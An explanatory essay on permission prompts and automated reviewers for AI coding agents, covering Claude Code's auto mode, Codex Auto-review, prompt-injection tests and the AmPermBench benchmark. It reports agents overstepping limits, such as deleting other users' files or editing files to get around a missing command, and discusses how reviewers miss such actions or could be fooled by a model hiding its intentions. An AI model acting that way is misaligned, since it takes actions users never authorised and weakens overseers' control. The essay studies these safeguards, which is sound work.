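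Counting regular use as consent removes much of the annoyance but creates another problem. Pixel Envy's *Screen Recording Alert Changes in MacOS 15.1 Beta* quotes the Apple commentator John Gruber, who asked why Apple hadn't done this from the start, and a reply from the writer Benjamin Brooks, who pointed out that companies install software that records employees' screens. Such software can run all day whether or not the employee wants it, so regular use doesn't show that the employee consents. Apple's 15.1 release also lets the owners of managed devices turn off the alerts, so an employer that records employees' screens can remove the reminder too.

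The change has the same weakness as a learned approver, because it treats an earlier yes as proof that the user understood and accepted the risk. Someone who clicked through the first dialog without reading it now gets fewer chances to reconsider.

### What the question should show

If a project's tests have changed and now reset a shared database, a developer won't learn this from a dialog that reads "Continue to allow `npm test *`?" She could read it carefully and still renew the rule by mistake.

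The experiment by Hossain and colleagues shows how much extra information can help. Its 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, split equally among four kinds of prompt. The last column of the table below gives the factor by which an approval should multiply the odds that a request is harmless.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Value of an approval |
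|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 1.7 |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 2.1 |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 2.7 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 3.6 |

The last design is the Cumulative Consent Ledger. In the invoice scenario, it displays a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that approval would send the attachment to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events behind this statement. The ledger doesn't indicate whether the action breaks her rule, so she has to judge that herself.

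In an exploratory analysis, the ledger did 7.9 percentage points better than the plain log after adjustment, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either design.

More detailed prompts suit renewals better than everyday approvals. At 33 seconds each, 1.3 renewals a day would take the developer about 43 seconds, while 100 everyday approvals would take 55 minutes. A renewal prompt can also show her what the agent has done under the rule, for example that `npm test` has run 640 times since March and has reset the shared database on every run since 3 May.

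That information should come from the program's own records. The ledger never uses the agent's account of its actions, because hidden instructions may have misled the agent. The records can also miss violations. In a separate test without human reviewers, the ledger's monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a reviewer would not have seen about one in nine.

Plain wording also matters. Apple made its Mac prompt more specific, but a reader on the TidBITS forum still didn't know what "requesting to bypass the system window picker" meant.

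### Changing the design, or making people touch the text

The information in a prompt helps only if the developer looks at it. One remedy is to vary the prompt's appearance, which slowed the decline in refusals in the field experiment by Vance and colleagues. The researchers made 16 variations, half of them animated, and switched each participant to a new set of four every four days.

Their statistical model allows a rough estimate of how long the benefit lasts. Each warning a person had seen lowered the odds of refusing a dangerous app by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the varied one, so the odds halved after about 26 and 58 warnings, respectively. If these rates applied to agent prompts, a developer who saw 100 prompts a day would reach both totals on the first day. With 1.3 renewal questions a day, she would reach them after about 20 and 45 days.

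Other designs make the user do something before she can approve. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tried several in *Your Attention Please*. One revealed the important text letter by letter. Another highlighted it with a short animation and kept the approve button disabled for a few seconds. Others required people to move the mouse across the text or retype it. These obstacles appeared only when someone moved towards the risky option, so refusing was always quick.

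To test the designs under heavy repetition, the researchers asked people to answer the same dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. The highlighted text was irrelevant at first, then changed without warning to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. Only 13% to 19% of people followed the instruction the first time it appeared when the dialog was plain or only used bright colours. With the designs that delayed people, 43% to 73% did, and retyping worked best. Bright colours had done surprisingly well in an earlier experiment where each person saw the dialog only once, so a short trial of a new prompt could make it look better than it is.

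In the visual search experiments, slowing people down didn't help them find rare targets. A delay may have worked here because it came with an animation that led people to the right line of text. Even so, its effect may fade with repetition. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the experiment with different amounts of habituation. With no special design, the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third as repetition increased. More repetition also weakened some of the designs that delayed people, but not the two that made them interact with the changed text.

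The task was artificial, with nothing at stake, and people annoyed by the delays may have been more eager to press "No". The designs also take time. The mouse movement took a median of 37 seconds the first time and less than five once people had learned it. Such a delay would be too slow for every test run but reasonable for an occasional renewal.

The software also has to choose the right text for the user to retype. If the developer must retype `npm test` to renew the rule, she will look closely at the command, which is the one part that hasn't changed. She would learn more from retyping the name of the database that the tests now reset.

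### If nobody answers

Many requests to renew a rule will appear while the developer is asleep or in a meeting. The software can treat silence as a no and suspend the rule, or treat it as a yes and let the agent continue. Apple's Mac prompt treats silence as a no. According to the University of Michigan's *New Alerts in MacOS Sequoia Regarding Screensharing or Finding a Local Device*, an affected app can't share the screen unless the user grants access, which someone might discover only at the start of a presentation.

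The better default depends on what the rule allows. Let q be the chance that the rule lets through something harmful before the developer answers, H the cost of that harm, and d the cost of the delay. Suspending the rule is worthwhile if

q × H > d.

Suppose that q is one in 500 and she loses an hour of work for each idle night. Suspension then makes sense only if the harm would be worse than losing 500 hours of work. A leaked customer database could easily be worse than that, but a deleted folder with a backup would be far less harmful.

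For actions that the user can undo, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. The software shouldn't record the end of a countdown as an approval, since the user may have been away from their desk. In the test of their ledger, by contrast, Hossain and colleagues blocked an action whenever the records were too incomplete to show what it would do.

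The software can grant partial permission. If the developer doesn't answer the question about `npm test *`, for example, the software could keep running the tests in a sandbox without network access. Most of the tests would probably still finish overnight, and none could reach the shared database.

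## Handing routine approvals to an automated reviewer

Expiry, audits and renewal questions use the user's attention. Claude Code's auto mode needs much less of it, because an automated reviewer handles most approvals. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another mode. It has since extended the default to its other plans.

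### What happens to one action

Suppose the developer asks for a bug fix and goes to lunch. Claude Code handles each action in a fixed order that Anthropic documents.

Auto mode checks saved rules first, so the agent runs `npm test` immediately under the developer's allow rule. But auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, so her rule for `python *` has no effect. The suspended rules include those for the whole shell, interpreters, and package managers' run commands, such as `npm run *`. They stay in her settings file and apply again when she leaves auto mode.

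If no rule determines whether an action is allowed, Claude Code allows most reads, and file edits inside the working directory, without review, with exceptions for certain protected files. Anthropic exempts these edits because the user can inspect them later through version control.

Nearly everything else goes to the automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier. In the design Anthropic described in March, the classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If its first answer is to block the action, it reasons at more length and decides again.

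The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code normally withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to argue for approval. It also withholds the results of tool calls so that instructions hidden in a web page can't reach the reviewer directly. But this also means that if the developer says "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job number from a list, the reviewer can't check whose job it is.

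After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

This limit may not stop a persistent agent in time. In one of Anthropic's tests, the reviewer missed 17% of harmful actions. At that rate, if its errors are independent, there is a 43% chance that at least one of three harmful attempts gets through (1 − 0.83³). The fallback also relies on a person who may not have been following the work. In Yan's experiment, people who saw only the actions a model passed to them still approved nearly half of the overreach.

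### What a user's request can and can't authorise

Auto mode has two kinds of block, and a user can clear the "soft" kind by asking for the exact action. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, "force-push this branch" authorises a force push, which overwrites the history on a shared server, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. Each approval normally covers only one action.

A "hard" block applies even if the user asks for the action. The built-in category is data exfiltration, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside service. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add other categories, and users can remove the built-in one by replacing the default list in their settings.

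### Why past clicks matter less

Suppose the developer approved forty force pushes last month without reading the prompts. A learned approver such as Hedwig would treat those approvals as evidence that she wants the next one. Auto mode's reviewer instead compares the next force push with what she has asked for in the current session and with general rules about danger, so her careless approvals don't make it more lenient.

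Handing routine approvals to an automated reviewer removes an important part of the loop that erodes human oversight. Habituation also matters less, since the reviewer caught dangerous commands at the same rate late in a session as early on. Suspending broad rules restores review for the many users who had allowed any Python command.

Earlier approvals can still mislead the reviewer. When Anthropic examined the harmful actions the reviewer had missed, it found that the reviewer had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Sometimes the user had approved something similar earlier in the session.

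The reviewer also can't learn a harmless but personal preference from the developer's refusals. If she dislikes adding outside packages and has refused ten of them, auto mode may still allow the eleventh, so she has to write that preference down.

### How permissions can still widen

Narrow rules still bypass the reviewer, so the developer's old rule for `npm test` would let the agent run her colleague's new tests without review, even though they reset the shared database. The `classifyAllShell` setting suspends every allow rule for shell commands while auto mode is on, but it adds some delay. Even this setting might not help here, because the reviewer would receive the command `npm test` but not the contents of the colleague's tests.

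Users can also add exceptions to the reviewer's rules, and blocks give them a reason to do so. After several blocks, Anthropic's software may offer to draft a description of the systems the user trusts, based on the project's files, existing allow rules and commands from recent sessions. The user must accept or discard the whole draft, though she can edit it after accepting. If she accepts it without reading it, she has again granted a standing permission out of momentary irritation.

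The same tool can also narrow permissions. After saving the draft, it offers to delete allow rules that auto mode ignores or that approve destructive commands. Few products prompt users to delete such rules.

### Knowing less about what the agent does

In an article for Anthropic, *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, said employees no longer had to monitor their agents for hours.

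For most users, that is the point of auto mode. But someone who hasn't watched the work knows less about it when the agent needs help, a problem Mitchell and colleagues raised about automation in general. Auto mode takes away less knowledge if the user was already approving prompts without reading them, because she wasn't learning much from them.

Some of the people Vorwerck interviewed keep manual control where they care most. One engineer turns off auto mode and checks each command when working on live infrastructure. The Nuro engineer does the same when the agent reviews a colleague's code, and the Garner manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These are satisfied customers in promotional material, so their accounts don't show how often ordinary users take such care.

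### Error rates on Anthropic's own data

In March, Anthropic published error rates from three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Review | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

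The second stage cuts false alarms from 850 to 40 in every 10,000 harmless actions, but it also lets more harmful ones through. The 17% miss rate rests on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found those cases because an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewer might miss more often.

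Suppose one reviewed action in 500 is harmful. In 10,000 actions, a reviewer with these error rates would block about 17 of the 20 harmful ones and 40 harmless ones. A person who caught 13.6% would stop fewer than three of the 20. But about seven in ten of the reviewer's blocks would be false alarms, so a user who looks through the blocked actions might start approving retries by habit.

Anthropic also cites Gusto, a software company where about 10% of sessions included a block, as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work", but false alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions has a 10% chance of at least one block even if every action is harmless.

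### Why the flagged-session comparison is uncertain

Among the flagged sessions from real use, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious unrequested harm, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic reports that manual approval did worse at every severity level it tested.

But how the safety systems picked sessions could explain the whole gap. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 20 of them with serious harm, and the systems flagged all 20. If they flagged 317 manual sessions in total but 833 auto sessions, serious harm would appear in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto sessions, even though auto mode had prevented no harm.

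If the systems instead flagged a smaller share of auto sessions, auto mode's real advantage would be larger than the published one. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode or how many there were altogether, so the comparison is consistent with a large benefit but can't establish one.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic also paid for outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and recommended improvements. Across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were designed to expose weaknesses, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

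Trajectory Labs tested attacks that hide instructions in the content an agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with permission checks off. The models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, so the test provides little evidence of what the reviewer adds.

The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative on that point. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with its automated reviewer on, a reduction of about two thirds. Full access also removes the sandbox, which may account for some of the difference. The comparison between companies warrants caution because Anthropic commissioned it, the test left out both companies' own browser safeguards, and OpenAI updated its reviewer soon afterwards.

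### From code to other Claude apps

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Its published safety data covers only Claude Code. The results may not carry over to office work, because users can't take back a sent email the way developers can often undo a bad edit with version control.

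### Codex reviews only what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI released Auto-review, an automated reviewer for Codex, in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer replaces the user only when the agent asks to leave its sandbox. In the sample that Trębacz and colleagues published, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 such requests and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven refused requests.

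A model's 99% approval rate doesn't show how attentively it reviews requests, any more than a person's 97% rate does. In tests with synthetic cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overreach and 99.3% of the main kinds of attack through hidden instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers sometimes misled the reviewer, and that it isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make its requests look harmless or do damage within the sandbox.

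### AmPermBench and the limits a user leaves unstated

The companies' own tests mostly concern actions that are dangerous in themselves. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests for routine technical work, such as cancelling jobs or cleaning up old files. Each request has a clear goal but deliberately vague limits, and an answer key defines what the agent may change.

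Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond those limits. One reason is that 36.8% of all changes were edits to project files, which never reach the reviewer. When the intended clean-up command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing the underlying files. Among the 160 actions that reached the reviewer, it missed 70.3% of those outside the limits and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17% figure, because the tasks were so different.

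Yang, Zhou and colleagues used the same benchmark to find out why reviewers fail (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). They recorded the actions of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Then they had each product's reviewer judge the same actions again, with and without a sentence in the request that stated the limits.

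| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved | The same, with limits stated | Permitted actions blocked | The same, with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The products' rates aren't directly comparable, because each reviewer judged only its own agent's actions. Claude Code's agent proposed 24 out-of-scope actions and Codex's proposed 84. Decisions also varied between runs, and Claude Code's reviewer had approved 54% of those 24 actions the first time.

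Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that wasn't in the request or anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say to delete only her own. No reviewer could reliably infer that limit, and stronger models didn't solve the problem. With a stronger model, Codex's reviewer approved 82 of the 84 actions, up from 77.

A user who saw a prompt for that deletion might have recognised a colleague's files, if the prompt named them and she read it. She knows things the reviewer doesn't, although the benchmark didn't test how often people use such knowledge. The result also fits the earlier replay of real sessions, in which auto mode stopped only six of 291 actions that went beyond what users had approved.

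Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the extra sentence, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. But the researchers took those sentences from the answer key, and a real user would have to think of the limits herself. Auto mode may make this harder, because it encourages the agent to keep working rather than ask clarifying questions.

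Some errors remained for other reasons. Codex's reviewer rates both the risk of an action and how clearly the user authorised it. OpenAI says the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones with enough authorisation. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 medium-risk actions as having little authorisation but approved 16 of them anyway. It usually did so because the effects seemed small or reversible, though a colleague whose files the agent deleted might not agree that the effects were small.

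### The dispute over opacity and control

Michael and Roesner object that commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and a model that reviews actions with little transparency. Their strongest example is the hidden review they found in the Claude chatbot. The only settings were "Needs approval", "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could turn the review off only by blocking the tool.

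Users can turn off auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex. Anthropic's help page now lists a manual mode for Claude's browser extension and desktop app. In this mode, Claude asks before each action.

Auto mode is still hard to inspect. Anthropic hasn't released its source code, so *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, could test the reviewer only by getting Claude to propose particular actions inside the product. In many sessions, the only explanation for a block was "Blocked by classifier". According to Anthropic's newer documentation, the explanation usually names the rule involved. Users can also print the built-in rules, but these don't show how the model will apply them in a given case. OpenAI, by contrast, has published the code for Auto-review.

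The usual reply is that tired users have little control to lose, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% in Anthropic's experiment supports this. That is a good argument for making automated review the default, but not for hiding it or removing the option to turn it off. Some people do read the few requests that matter to them, and a careful reader may have information about her work that the model lacks.

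Claude Code lets users keep those few prompts. If the developer adds an ask rule for `git push *`, the agent must ask her before running a matching command, even in auto mode. She could instead type "don't push until I review", but Anthropic warns that this instruction can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation, so the saved rule is safer.
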